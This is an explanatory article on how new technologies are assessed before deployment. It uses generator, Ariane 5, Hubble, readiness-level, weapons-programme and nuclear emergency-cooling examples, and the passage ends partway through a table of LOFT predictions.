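# How a new technology's performance is assessed before deployment: assumption, calculation and test

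## What is the difference between an assumed, a calculated and a tested capability?

Pre-deployment assessment is the work of finding out what a new system will do before people depend on it. Space agencies, armed forces, hospitals and software companies all do some version of it, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now working out their own. Methods differ a good deal between fields, but in all of them people must decide whether to deploy a system before anyone has seen it do exactly that job, in that place, for those people. The decision therefore rests on beliefs about how the system will perform, and some of those beliefs are much better supported than others.

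Suppose a hospital has a backup generator rated at 500 kilowatts, and its operating theatres, intensive care and other critical areas together need 400 kilowatts when the mains fail. Nobody has ever run the generator with the hospital connected to it. If the manager counts on it because it is new and came from a good manufacturer, its ability to power these areas is an *assumed capability*, meaning one that the plan relies on without a test or a checked calculation.

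An engineer then adds up the electrical demand of each critical area, takes the manufacturer's bench data for the engine and the alternator, corrects for summer heat, and concludes that the generator will carry the load. The hospital now has *calculated adequacy*, a judgment that the system will meet its requirement, based on a model and component data without a test of the whole system. If the staff then cut the mains, and the generator takes on the full 400-kilowatt load and carries it for eight hours, the hospital has a *tested capability*, performance observed in a stated system under stated conditions.

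"Calculated adequacy" is a descriptive phrase here, not a standard term of engineering. In NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the US space agency's systems engineering handbook, the nearest word is "analysis": predicting whether a design is suitable from calculated data or from tests of lower-level parts, generally because no finished product is available yet. "Test" there means using the product itself to obtain detailed data, and NASA ranks it as the most resource-intensive way to verify anything. That cost is one reason why so much performance stays calculated. It does not explain why so much stays assumed. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), the work of the audit office of the US Congress, experts have found that many programme managers assume they can deliver advanced upgrades on a tight budget with no evidence that the technology will perform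 in its operating environment. (The guide's remedy includes a nine-level scale of technology readiness.)

By definition, a tested capability has been shown only under stated conditions. The Minnesota Department of Health (2016) requires health care facilities to run their diesel generators under load at least once a month, for at least 30 minutes. One accepted method is to load the engine enough to reach the exhaust temperature its manufacturer recommends, which the department thinks is unlikely below about 30 percent of the rated output. For the generator in the example, 30 percent is 150 kilowatts. A hospital that ran its monthly test at that level would have good evidence that the engine starts and carries 150 kilowatts for half an hour. Its ability to carry 400 kilowatts through a night would still be a calculated capability, though partly supported by the test.

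The monthly run also checks whether the engine will start, which the engineer's calculation leaves out. When Forth Valley Royal Hospital in Scotland lost mains power in January 2025, its backup generator failed to start, and critical areas went without power for 70 minutes while staff worked by torchlight. Keith, who describes the incident in *What happens when generators fail?*, works for a maker of generator-testing equipment, so he has an interest in recommending more tests. The incident still shows that a generator can fail to start, however carefully an engineer has added up the kilowatts.

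### Requirement, margin and validation

A *requirement* is a statement of what the system must do, precise enough that someone can later tell whether it did. For example, "Deliver 400 kilowatts within ten seconds of a mains failure, and hold it for eight hours" is precise enough, whereas "Keep the hospital running" is too vague.

The *margin* is the distance between the performance that people expect of a system and the limit at which it fails its requirement. If *C* is the generator's expected capacity and *R* the load it has to carry, the margin is *C* − *R*, or 500 − 400 = 100 kilowatts. Suppose hot weather cuts the engine's output by a tenth and the hospital installs a scanner that draws 30 kilowatts. Capacity falls to 450, the load rises to 430, and the margin shrinks to 20. A 5 percent error in the capacity figure (22.5 kilowatts) would then be enough to eliminate it. Because a margin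 is a difference between two larger numbers, a small mistake in either can remove most of it. Like any other belief, a margin can be assumed, calculated or tested. NASA's engineers run qualification tests at the extremes of a design's expected environment partly to confirm the margins they calculated.

The engineer's calculation is a model of the hospital that needs *validation*, which means comparing a model or a test with the real thing it is meant to represent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), the standing US military instruction on the subject, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the world "from the perspective of the specific intended use", so a model's validity depends on what it is used for. If the calculation predicts 400 kilowatts and the meters read 395 on a working day in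 April, the model is valid for working days in April, but nobody has yet shown that it holds in a heatwave with every chiller running.

"Validation" also has a slightly different sense, which NASA contrasts with verification. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what the customer needs in the place of use. A generator that delivers its specified 400 kilowatts to a hospital that needs 430 passes verification but fails validation. The two senses of validation are closely related, since both involve comparing a stand-in (a model or a specification) with the real situation.

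### Developmental and operational tests

Two tests of the same machine can give quite different results, depending on who runs them and where. A *developmental test* compares a system or its components with the requirements and specifications, so that the developers know how well the design meets them. This is roughly the definition in *Development Test and Evaluation* from AcqNotes, an unofficial guide to US defence purchasing. Engineers or trained technicians usually run these tests in a controlled setting, which makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. In an *operational test*, the intended users operate the complete system in realistic conditions. For the generator, a technician would run a developmental test in the yard with an artificial load, while the night electrician would run an operational test in the dark, using the real switchgear to supply the real wards.

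Reliability can be much lower in operational tests than in developmental ones. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) reported that the mean time to first failure was typically two to four times shorter in operational tests. A vehicle that averaged 200 hours before its first breakdown in developmental tests would then average 50 to 100 hours in operational ones. The report also cited a 2000 Defense Science Board finding that 80 percent of recent US Army systems brought to operational test had not reached even half of their required reliability.

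These figures are old and concern the reliability of weapons. Rough field conditions explain only part of the gap between developmental and field results. The National Research Council panel thought that contractors and officials also tended to choose test situations in which a system would do well, because programmes with early failures lost funding to programmes that seemed to have none. The panel did not estimate how much each factor contributed. The developmental results could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the reliability soldiers would get.

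### The assurance case

Engineers write an *assurance case* to explain why anyone should trust a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as a claim (what must hold for the system to be acceptable), evidence (what people have observed that bears on the claim) and an argument that connects the two. For the hospital, the claim might be that critical areas will have power within ten seconds of any mains failure this winter. The evidence is the log of monthly runs. The argument, which people rarely write down, is that a monthly run resembles a winter power cut in the respects that matter.

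A bad argument is harder to notice than missing evidence, because the file is full and every test in it is genuine. Richard and colleagues point out that evidence always comes from a particular article, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures, and that it supports a claim about the system in use only so far as each of these matches reality. All four can go wrong with the generator. A mechanic may have replaced the fuel pump since the last run, which changes the article. The runs took place on mild mornings and sampled 150 kilowatts, not 400. The log recorded voltage, but the hospital cares whether the ventilators kept working. Richard and colleagues are concerned with AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools), which they think weaken the assumptions that make this kind of inference safe.

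The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is probably the clearest case of good evidence being used to support the wrong claim. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its design was practically the same as one already flying successfully on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster. A number related to that velocity exceeded the limit the software could handle, and the computer in the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running identical software, shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later.

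The supplier of Ariane 5's reference units tested them rigorously against every environmental factor, beyond what the rocket would demand, but never ran them through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight, including the trajectory, with much of the real equipment in place, but they used software in place of the two reference units. Neither kind of test therefore ran the real unit under Ariane 5 flight conditions. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that testing the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. It accepted that the engineers had technically valid reasons for leaving the units out of the simulations, but objected to the assumption that earlier qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had already validated the unit for Ariane 5.

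### Claims that something cannot happen

The claims so far have mostly been that a system will do its job. Plans also contain many claims that a system cannot cause a certain harm, such as that the generator cannot feed current back into the street and electrocute a repair worker. These are easier to overlook, because a promised function that nobody has tried leaves an obvious gap in the test programme, but a harm that people merely assume is impossible leaves no such gap.

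Ariane 5 relied on an assumption that was worded like a calculated result. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error when converted from one number format to another. To keep the computer's workload under 80 percent, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety." One of those three caused the conversion error that led to the rocket's destruction. The belief that its value could not grow too large was correct for Ariane 4, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it for Ariane 5. The partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system.

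Tests can support positive claims more easily than negative ones. One successful run shows that the generator can carry 400 kilowatts, but no number of uneventful runs shows that it can never feed power into the grid, since, as Richard and colleagues put it, testing reveals the presence of faults and not their absence. Support for a negative claim therefore tends to come from the design. If a mechanical interlock prevents the generator and the grid from being connected at the same time, the claim no longer depends on the whole installation but on one piece of metal, which an electrician can inspect. Broad positive claims have the same problem as negative ones, because saying that the generator will start every time means saying that it cannot fail to start.

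### How the grades mix

Capabilities do not belong neatly to one grade, because every test contains assumptions about its own setup. One such assumption led to the flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope, which astronomers could not focus properly after its launch in April 1990. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) found that the contractor, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the main mirror into the wrong shape, with an error ten times the permitted tolerance. Perkin-Elmer had tested the mirror repeatedly during polishing, but the tests relied on a reflective null corrector, an optical device that served as the template for the mirror's surface. A lens in that device was 1.3 millimetres out of place, so Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror to match a faulty template. Nobody had verified the device's dimensions after assembly.

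Two other instruments showed the error before launch, but people dismissed both as faulty. They had some reason to believe the reflective null corrector instead, since it was the only instrument the plan treated as precise enough for the mirror. But a less precise instrument could still detect an error ten times the tolerance. NASA had accepted a plan that relied on a single test method, and the company had considered and rejected some simple extra tests that would have guarded against a gross mistake.

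Calculations in turn depend on tests. The generator calculation is only as accurate as the bench data used in it. Hubble's investigators also used a calculation to explain the telescope's blurred images. They measured the misplaced lens, calculated how a displacement of 1.3 millimetres would affect the mirror, and found that it accounted in detail for the blurring. That calculation deserves more trust than the tests that had passed the mirror, because the investigators had measured the lens's position and could compare the result with the images from orbit.

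A capability labelled "tested" can therefore still rest on assumptions, and a planner who tried to remove them all would never finish. It is more useful to identify the untested belief on which the decision depends. If the hospital's true load is 420 kilowatts and not 400, a generator that really delivers 500 can still supply it, and nobody needs to change the plan. But if the starter battery is dead, the generator won't start, whatever else is in the engineer's file, and a short run next week would reveal the fault. The critical belief need not concern anything new or difficult. On Hubble it concerned the spacing of a lens in a piece of workshop equipment. On Ariane 5 it concerned a software routine that had no purpose after lift-off on the new rocket, but which the programme had kept for commonality with the old one.

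## How do planners find the untested assumptions in a plan?

The mistaken beliefs behind the faults in Hubble's mirror and Ariane 5's software went uncorrected because nobody had singled them out for a proper check. Planners have at least two established methods for finding such beliefs in time. A *technology readiness assessment* grades how far each technology in a system has been demonstrated. *Assumption-based planning* starts from the plan and looks for any belief, including those about budgets, suppliers or enemies, that would force a change of plan if it proved false.

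### The five steps of a readiness assessment

The US Department of Defense and NASA have carried out readiness assessments since the 1990s. GAO consulted more than 180 experts and set out a common five-step procedure in its 2020 guide.

The first step is to write a plan and choose a team. The programme manager or the developer drafts the plan, which sets out how to define each grade, how much evidence a grade needs, and how the report will treat dissent, so that people do not argue about these points after seeing the results. GAO recommends a team of three to five experts, generally from outside the programme. The programme manager often recruits them, which is an obvious weakness. Where outsiders are scarce, GAO suggests that an independent board review the team's work.

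Next, the team chooses the *critical technologies*. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements on time and within budget. The team works from a breakdown of the whole system and records why it included or excluded each technology. This is probably the most important step for finding assumptions, because nobody will grade a technology that was left off the list.

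Planners can easily leave familiar equipment off a list of critical technologies. When the Army failed to list all those in its Crusader artillery system, the Department of Defense said this was partly because the Army had long experience with some of them. Ariane 5's reference unit would have been just as easy to miss, although it was clearly being used in a new way. GAO also found that the Navy had omitted several technologies from its 2015 assessment of the Columbia class submarine, a $126 billion programme, and so had understated the risk. However, a list that is too long draws money away from the technologies that need the most work.

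In the third step, the team grades each critical technology. It checks that earlier tests used a suitable test article in a suitable environment, and that the results are good enough to support the grade. In the fourth step, the team writes its report. Managers check the facts and add a written response.

The last step is to use the findings. If a technology is immature, managers can switch to a proven alternative, relax the requirement, or write a plan for maturing it and revise the budget and schedule to match. GAO's experts thought a grade stays current for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

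### The nine levels

The grades are *technology readiness levels*. The scale grew out of a seven-level version that a NASA researcher devised in 1974. Agencies word the levels differently, but the usual definitions are roughly these:

| Level | What people have demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in observations or paper studies |
| 2 | A concept for applying them |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, through analysis and experiment |
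| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Better-integrated components working in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A full prototype in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified through tests |
| 9 | The finished system in successful use |

A *relevant environment* reproduces the features of real use that are most likely to make the technology fail. Suppose a manufacturer is developing a fuel cell to replace hospital generators. At level 4, its engineers connect a small cell to a power converter on a bench and produce electricity. At level 5, they test more realistic components in summer heat and under the sudden load changes of a hospital. At level 6, a near-complete prototype works under the same conditions in a test yard, and at level 7 a prototype supplies a working hospital.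 The move from 5 to 6 mostly changes the hardware, while the moves from 4 to 5 and from 6 to 7 mostly change its surroundings.

A lot of money depends on the difference between levels 6 and 7. GAO wants technologies to reach level 7 before a programme starts developing a product, while the Department of Defense prefers level 7 but accepts level 6. US law requires a major weapons programme to demonstrate its technology in a relevant environment before entering full development, and to run operational tests later.

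### Future Combat Systems

The Army's Future Combat Systems programme started in May 2003 with none of its critical technologies at level 7. The Army wanted to replace heavy armour with better information. A network connecting vehicles, aircraft, sensors and missiles would help soldiers in light vehicles see and hit the enemy first.

GAO's 2020 guide reports that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature halfway through development, after five years and $12 billion. The original audit, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), supports that figure, but only by GAO's own standard of level 7, which two technologies had reached. Another 30 were at level 6, the minimum that the Department of Defense accepts, so by the department's standard 32 of the 44 were mature enough and 12 were not. Quoted alone, "42 of 44" wrongly suggests that almost nothing in the programme worked.

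Even by the milder count, the Army fell short of its expectation that every technology would reach level 6 by 2006. In August 2006, 35 of 46 technologies (76 percent) had reached that level. By July 2007, the count was 32 of 44 (73 percent). The Army had removed some technologies that were close to maturity and lowered the grades of others. One of the downgraded technologies was the active protection system, which was supposed to destroy incoming missiles before they hit a vehicle. The Army had graded it at level 6 based on a design that it then decided not to use, and the design it chose was only at level 5.

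The remaining schedule was hard to believe. The Army expected five of the 44 technologies to be at level 7 by the design review in 2011, and all of them by the production decision in 2013. So 39 technologies would have to reach level 7 in about two years, when only two had done so in the first four years.

Several of the immature technologies also depended on each other, so grading each one separately would not show how their shortfalls combine. A vehicle's survival depended on avoiding detection and attack, then on active protection, then on light armour. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently stops half of the attacks that reach it, so one attack in eight gets through. If each layer performs 10 percent worse and stops only 45 percent, about one in six gets through, an increase of a third.

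GAO dates the programme's cancellation to 2011. It attributes the decision to technical problems, the Army's acquisition strategy, cost and weak oversight, so immature technology was only one of several causes.

### What GAO's comparisons show about cause

GAO has compared programmes that started with mature and immature technologies since the 1990s. Its 2020 guide reproduces four cases from a 1999 study:

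| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the newest figures for the "middle tier", a route that the Department of Defense uses for weapons it hopes to prototype or field within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered this route with immature technologies, some of them at level 3 or 4. Of the eight programmes whose progress GAO reports as ongoing, seven still have immature technologies. Eleven programmes named no critical technologies when they started. One of these, the XM30 infantry vehicle, did not name any until seven years after it joined the route, and the Army judged several of them immature.

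The evidence fairly consistently links immature technology to delay. Two missile programmes with immature technologies, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, have delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year. The F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at technology readiness level 7 or higher, reached full-rate production within five years.

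Recent evidence on cost is much weaker. The combined cost of the 16 middle-tier programmes that GAO reviewed in both 2025 and 2026 fell by about 1 percent. Among the larger "major" programmes, 46 of 72 reported increases, totalling $122 billion, and the average time to deliver a first capability rose to more than 12 years. But these figures combine programmes that started with mature technologies and those that didn't. A year earlier, GAO had named both inflation and development delays among the causes of cost growth.

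The 1999 table does not isolate the effect of immature technology. GAO warns that the Comanche also suffered from changes to its scope, funding and pace. The two troubled products were Army weapons and the two successful ones were commercial, so they differed in much more than their readiness levels. Comparing the F-15EX with a hypersonic missile has a similar problem, since the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s and would probably have been easier to deliver anyway. Optimism may also lead to both immature technology and cost overruns, because a manager who overrates a sensor's readiness is likely to underestimate its price.

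Another problem is that people count delay from the official start of the programme. If a laboratory spends six years maturing a sensor before that date, those years aren't counted, even though soldiers waited through them too. The comparison therefore can't show that waiting for mature technology gets a weapon into use sooner.

GAO's evidence justifies distrusting the budget and schedule of a programme that starts with low grades, but a manager can't use it to work out how much money another year of preparation would save. GAO has recommended that rapid programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Department of Defense agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in its July 2026 report.

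### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning covers questions that a readiness assessment would not, such as whether Congress would keep paying for Future Combat Systems and whether the enemy would fight in a way that suited those systems. Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, developed the method for the Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993).

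Planners first list the assumptions behind the plan. They can do this by asking, for each action in the plan, what would have to be true for it to make sense. They then look for assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if its failure would significantly change the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the plan's lifetime.

For each of these assumptions, the planners choose *signposts*, which are events or measurements that warn that the assumption may be failing. They also choose *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

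Suppose a hospital plans to replace its diesel generator with a battery that stores 1,600 kilowatt-hours and should last 12 years. The battery can supply the critical load of 400 kilowatts for four hours. The plan assumes, among other things, that:

- no power cut will last more than four hours;
- the critical load will stay at 400 kilowatts;
- the battery will keep its capacity;
- the battery room will stay standing;
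- electricity will stay cheap.

The assumption about the price of electricity is vulnerable but unimportant here, because the hospital would need backup power at any price. The assumption about the battery room is important, but if the site is sound, nothing plausible would make it fail within 12 years. The other three assumptions are both important and vulnerable, and they can fail together. If the load rises to 430 kilowatts and age reduces the battery to 80 percent of its original capacity, or 1,280 kilowatt-hours, the battery will last 1,280 ÷ 430, or just under three hours.

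The hospital could use three signposts: a critical load above 410 kilowatts, an annual capacity test below 90 percent, and any local power cut longer than two hours. As a shaping action, it could put new scanners on a non-critical circuit. As a hedge, it could install a socket for a mobile generator and pay a company to deliver the generator on demand. The calculation shows that delivery within four hours would be too slow for an old battery, so the contract should specify two hours.

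The example also shows that a test can settle only some assumptions. Staff can measure the battery's capacity this week, but nobody can test how long the power cuts of the next decade will be. The hospital has to rely on signposts and hedges for that assumption.

The method's main weakness is that planners can examine only the assumptions they think of. If they all share a belief, they may never write it down, and the procedure gives them no way to detect that their list is incomplete. They can also misjudge which assumptions are vulnerable, as the Ariane 5 engineers did.

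### Objections to readiness levels

Readiness levels are ordinal: they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them. The step from 6 to 7 may take ten times as much work as the step from 3 to 4. In Future Combat Systems, the technology for merging data from different sensors took almost five years to move from level 4 to level 5, and the algorithms meant to keep the network's service reliable did not advance. Averaging the levels also makes no sense, since a system with one technology at level 9 and another at level 3 is not at level 6. GAO's 2026 assessment avoids this by showing each programme's least mature technology. The 2020 guide points to separate scales that rate how difficult the next step will be.

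Integration is a more serious problem, because mature parts can still fail when engineers put them together. The Army's engineers stopped tracking technologies at level 6 because they considered everything after that to be integration. GAO disagreed, arguing that fitting a technology into the space, weight and power available is a large part of what level 7 means. A technology can therefore be at level 7 in one system and lower in another. For example, the Army graded the Excalibur artillery shell at level 7, and existing howitzers fired it, but Army reports warned that it might not be fully compatible with the programme's new cannon.

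Some organisations now also grade the readiness of the connections between parts and of whole systems. This helps planners look in the right place for untested assumptions, but averaging or multiplying the grades is still unsound because they give only the order of the levels, not the distance between them.

Software is also hard to grade on this scale because an update can change a program after the team has graded it. The Defense Department and NASA have written separate definitions for software. These clarify the wording, but they don't make an old grade apply to a new version. The levels also don't measure how much work is involved. The estimate for Future Combat Systems grew from about 32 million lines of code to 95 million, though the Army attributed the latest part of that increase to counting operating-system software for the first time.

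People who need a good grade may also press for one. GAO notes that managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding, and that contractors tend to be optimistic before they win the contract. The Army produced its 2007 grades for Future Combat Systems without independent review. Outside experts and rules of evidence agreed beforehand make a grade harder to inflate, but organisations can still argue over terms such as "relevant environment", which they define differently. A manager can also use a low grade to resist superiors who want to push an immature technology into the programme.

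In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data. Their version runs from level 0, for first principles, to level 9, for deployment. At level 7 the team integrates the model with the systems and data around it, and at level 9 the team must watch for changes in the incoming data. Reviewers examine the project at each level, using a short document that records information including the system's data, assumptions and known limitations. A project can return to an earlier level if someone finds a fault.

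This scheme addresses the objections about integration and software better than the original scale does. But its grades are still ordinal, and reviewers can still come under pressure. Lavin and colleagues' example projects show that teams can use the scheme, but not that they get better results than similar teams without it.

A grade on this scale also applies only to a particular use. Suppose a model that forecasts electricity demand has earned a level 9 by working well for years at one hospital. Another hospital, with different scanners and a different climate, would be putting an old technology to a new use, so its team would have to list the model as critical and grade it again instead of copying the level 9 into its own plan.

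## When can a calculation stand in for a test?

Planners sometimes find an important, vulnerable assumption that nobody can test directly. The United States has not detonated a nuclear weapon since September 1992, yet its weapons laboratories have to judge every year whether the weapons in the stockpile would work. No electricity company will cut the main pipe of a working reactor to test whether the emergency cooling would save the fuel. In both cases, people have to rely on calculations of whether the system would work, so planners need some way to tell a good calculation from a bad one.

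### Comparing margin with uncertainty

The weapons laboratories use a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. Designers identify the steps a weapon has to complete, and for each one they estimate the margin, *M*, and the uncertainty in that margin, *U*. In a two-stage weapon, for instance, the first stage has to release enough energy to set off the second. *M* is the energy designers expect from the first stage minus the least the second stage needs, and *U* is the amount by which that difference could plausibly be wrong. If *M*/*U* is comfortably above 1, the step should succeed even if designers have overestimated the margin by as much as *U*. If it is below 1, a plausible error could eliminate the margin.

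A reactor makes an easier example (the figures are invented). Suppose the fuel must stay below 2,200°F in an accident, and the engineers' best estimate of its peak temperature is 1,800°F, with an uncertainty *U* of 250°F. The margin *M* is then 400°F, and *M*/*U* = 400 ÷ 250 = 1.6. A reviewer notices that nobody has ever compared one part of the model with an experiment, and judges that an error there could shift the result by another 200°F. The reactor hasn't changed, but *U* rises to 450°F and the ratio falls to 400 ÷ 450 = 0.89.

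The company can redesign the reactor to run cooler, which raises *M*, or pay for an experiment, which may lower *U*. If the experiment reduced the extra uncertainty from 200°F to 50°F, the ratio would rise to 400 ÷ 300, or 1.33.

The reviewer added the two uncertainties together, which allows for both errors being at their worst at once. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 320°F and a passing ratio of 1.25. This is reasonable for errors that are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, but harder to defend for an unchecked part of the model, because nobody knows whether its error is independent of the rest or whether 200°F was a good guess.

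The ratio is also hard to interpret unless the engineers state what *U* covers. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and 250°F represents two standard deviations, a ratio of 1.6 implies about a 1 in 1,500 chance of exceeding the limit. The chance rises to about 1 in 18 if 250°F represents only one standard deviation.

The weapons laboratories check their models against the records of more than 1,000 earlier nuclear tests and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so they don't rely on calculation alone. The records become a less reliable guide as the weapons age and manufacturers replace parts, because both changes make the weapons less like any that were tested.

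### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor engineers had no such archive in the early 1970s, when US regulators, manufacturers and critics argued for two years about whether calculations were good enough evidence that a reactor's emergency cooling system would work.

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water through the core under enough pressure to keep it liquid at around 300°C. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and most of the water boils or sprays out in less than a minute, a phase called *blowdown*. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 percent of the reactor's full power, or more than 200 megawatts in a plant that produces 3,500 megawatts of heat. The emergency system has to get water back into the core before the thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, called the *cladding*, overheat, turn brittle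 and break up.

Emergency cooling became more important as reactors grew. According to Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the US nuclear regulator, only six privately owned and relatively small nuclear plants were supplying the grid by 1962. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at a fixed price, and manufacturers then promoted even larger ones as cheaper per unit of power. By the later 1960s, experts advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could no longer assume that the containment building around a large reactor would hold a molten core. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

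The main evidence that the cooling would work came from computer codes. These codes divide the reactor into small volumes and calculate, in steps of a fraction of a second, how much water, steam and heat passes between them. They start from laws that are not in doubt, such as the conservation of mass and energy, but they also need formulas for things like how fast a boiling mixture escapes through a hole. Engineers had fitted these formulas to experiments on single pipes and heated rods, and nobody had tested the whole system in a nuclear reactor.

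In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho ran small experiments known as *semiscale*. The mock core was only 9 inches long and had electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The engineers opened a break in the piping and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel held the water back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC's calculations had not predicted this.

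Semiscale was a poor model of a real reactor. It was much smaller than a commercial plant, whose core is about 12 feet tall, and it had one coolant loop where a large plant has up to four. The water also followed passages of a different shape. Size alone can distort the result. If an engineer shrinks every dimension of a vessel by a factor of ten, each litre of water inside touches ten times as much hot metal, so a larger share of it boils and the extra steam can block the flow. A manufacturer could fairly reply that the experiments hadn't shown its own plant to be unsafe. However, the equations in the codes were supposed to hold for small vessels too, so Semiscale was better evidence that the codes could not yet predict where emergency water would go than it was of how a real reactor would behave.

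The AEC's interim criteria of June 1971 required a company seeking a licence to show, by approved calculation methods, that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, argued that nobody knew whether the emergency systems would work, and called for a halt to new operating licences. Public hearings ran from January 1972 into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the computer codes used for these calculations. The manufacturers replied that the assumptions were already so pessimistic that the remaining errors hardly mattered.

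Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, strongly supported nuclear power, but he told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that he distrusted very elaborate calculations of complex situations unless someone had checked them with full-scale experiments. Where a failure would be serious, he wanted experiments close to the real system in scale and complexity, to verify that the computer codes erred on the safe side.

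A full-scale experiment was hard to arrange because it would mean building a large reactor in order to break it. Each break would show only what happens with one size of hole in one place. The AEC had been planning a smaller nuclear experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), since the early 1960s, but it was years behind schedule.

The AEC adopted its final rule at the end of 1973, without waiting for LOFT. The rule lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and allowed no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness to oxidise. Companies could still rely on calculations, but an appendix to the rule, Appendix K, told them what to assume. Among other things, they had to assume that:

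- radioactive decay produces 20 percent more heat than the standard figure;
- emergency water injected while escaping steam can still sweep it out of the break does nothing to cool the core;
- once the boiling water loses contact with a piece of cladding, it does not wet that piece again during blowdown;
- the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment happens at the same time.

The second assumption applies the semiscale result almost unchanged to the early part of the accident. The AEC raised the estimated temperature and did not claim to know the uncertainty, *U*. A plant with a calculated peak of 2,150°F would therefore probably stay much cooler in a real accident, but nobody knew how much cooler until LOFT began its nuclear experiments in December 1978.

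### What the LOFT experiments measured

LOFT was a working reactor with a maximum power of 50 megawatts. Reeder (1979), in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3*, explains that its designers wanted it to reproduce the main events of an accident in a commercial plant in the same order, at about the same times and with similar magnitudes. In the first two nuclear experiments, L2-2 and L2-3, the operators opened fast valves to imitate a complete break in one of a large reactor's four inlet pipes. They ran L2-2 at 25 megawatts and L2-3, in May 1979, at 37 megawatts. At 37 megawatts, the hottest part of the fuel produced as much heat per metre as the fuel in a commercial reactor does in normal operation.

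The highest recorded cladding temperatures were 789 K (about 960°F) in L2-2 and 914 K (about 1,190°F) in L2-3, both below the licensing limit of 1,478 K (2,200°F). In L2-3, the hottest cladding began to dry out and heat up within a second of the break, and its temperature peaked after five seconds. By eight seconds, water had rewetted the whole core and cooled it sharply. The first emergency pump started at 14 seconds, so the emergency system can't have caused this early cooling.

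Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, traced the upward flow of water through the core to what happened at the break. After about three seconds, hot water from the core reached the broken pipe and began to boil, which choked the flow. Less water then left through the break than arrived from the unbroken loop, where the pumps were still running, and the surplus went down the side of the vessel and up through the core.

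The hot rods then dried out a second time, and the emergency system had to finish cooling them. Its water began to flow down the side of the vessel at 18 seconds, filled the bottom by about 35 and had cooled all the fuel by 54. To be cautious, the operators had set the flow to represent a plant that had lost one set of emergency pumps and all the water injected into the broken loop. Reeder found no sign of damaged fuel. The test was much better evidence than semiscale about whether emergency water can reach a nuclear core, although the reactor had only about one-hundredth of the power of a large commercial one.

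The codes had not predicted the early cooling in L2-2. Before the experiment, the LOFT team used a code called RELAP4/MOD6 to make a *best-estimate* calculation, meant to give the most likely result rather than a pessimistic one. White, Grush and Keeler reported in *Preliminary Posttest Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiment L2-2* (1979) that measured peak temperatures across 24 instruments averaged 166 K lower than predicted. They also found several mistakes in the original analysis. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *RELAP4/MOD6 predictions comparisons with LOFT LOCE L2-2 data* gives a similar diagnosis to Leach and Linebarger's: the code followed the general trends of pressure and flow well, but it probably overestimated the flow of water out of the break, which distorted the calculated flow through the core.

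Several organisations submitted predictions before the L2-3 experiment. The temperature differences below come from Reeder's preliminary quick-look report, and the times come from Reeder's *Supplement to Quick Look Report for LOFT LOCE L2-3* (1979).

| Calculation | Run by | Predicted peak, compared with 914 K measured | Time of predicted peak (measured: 5 s) |
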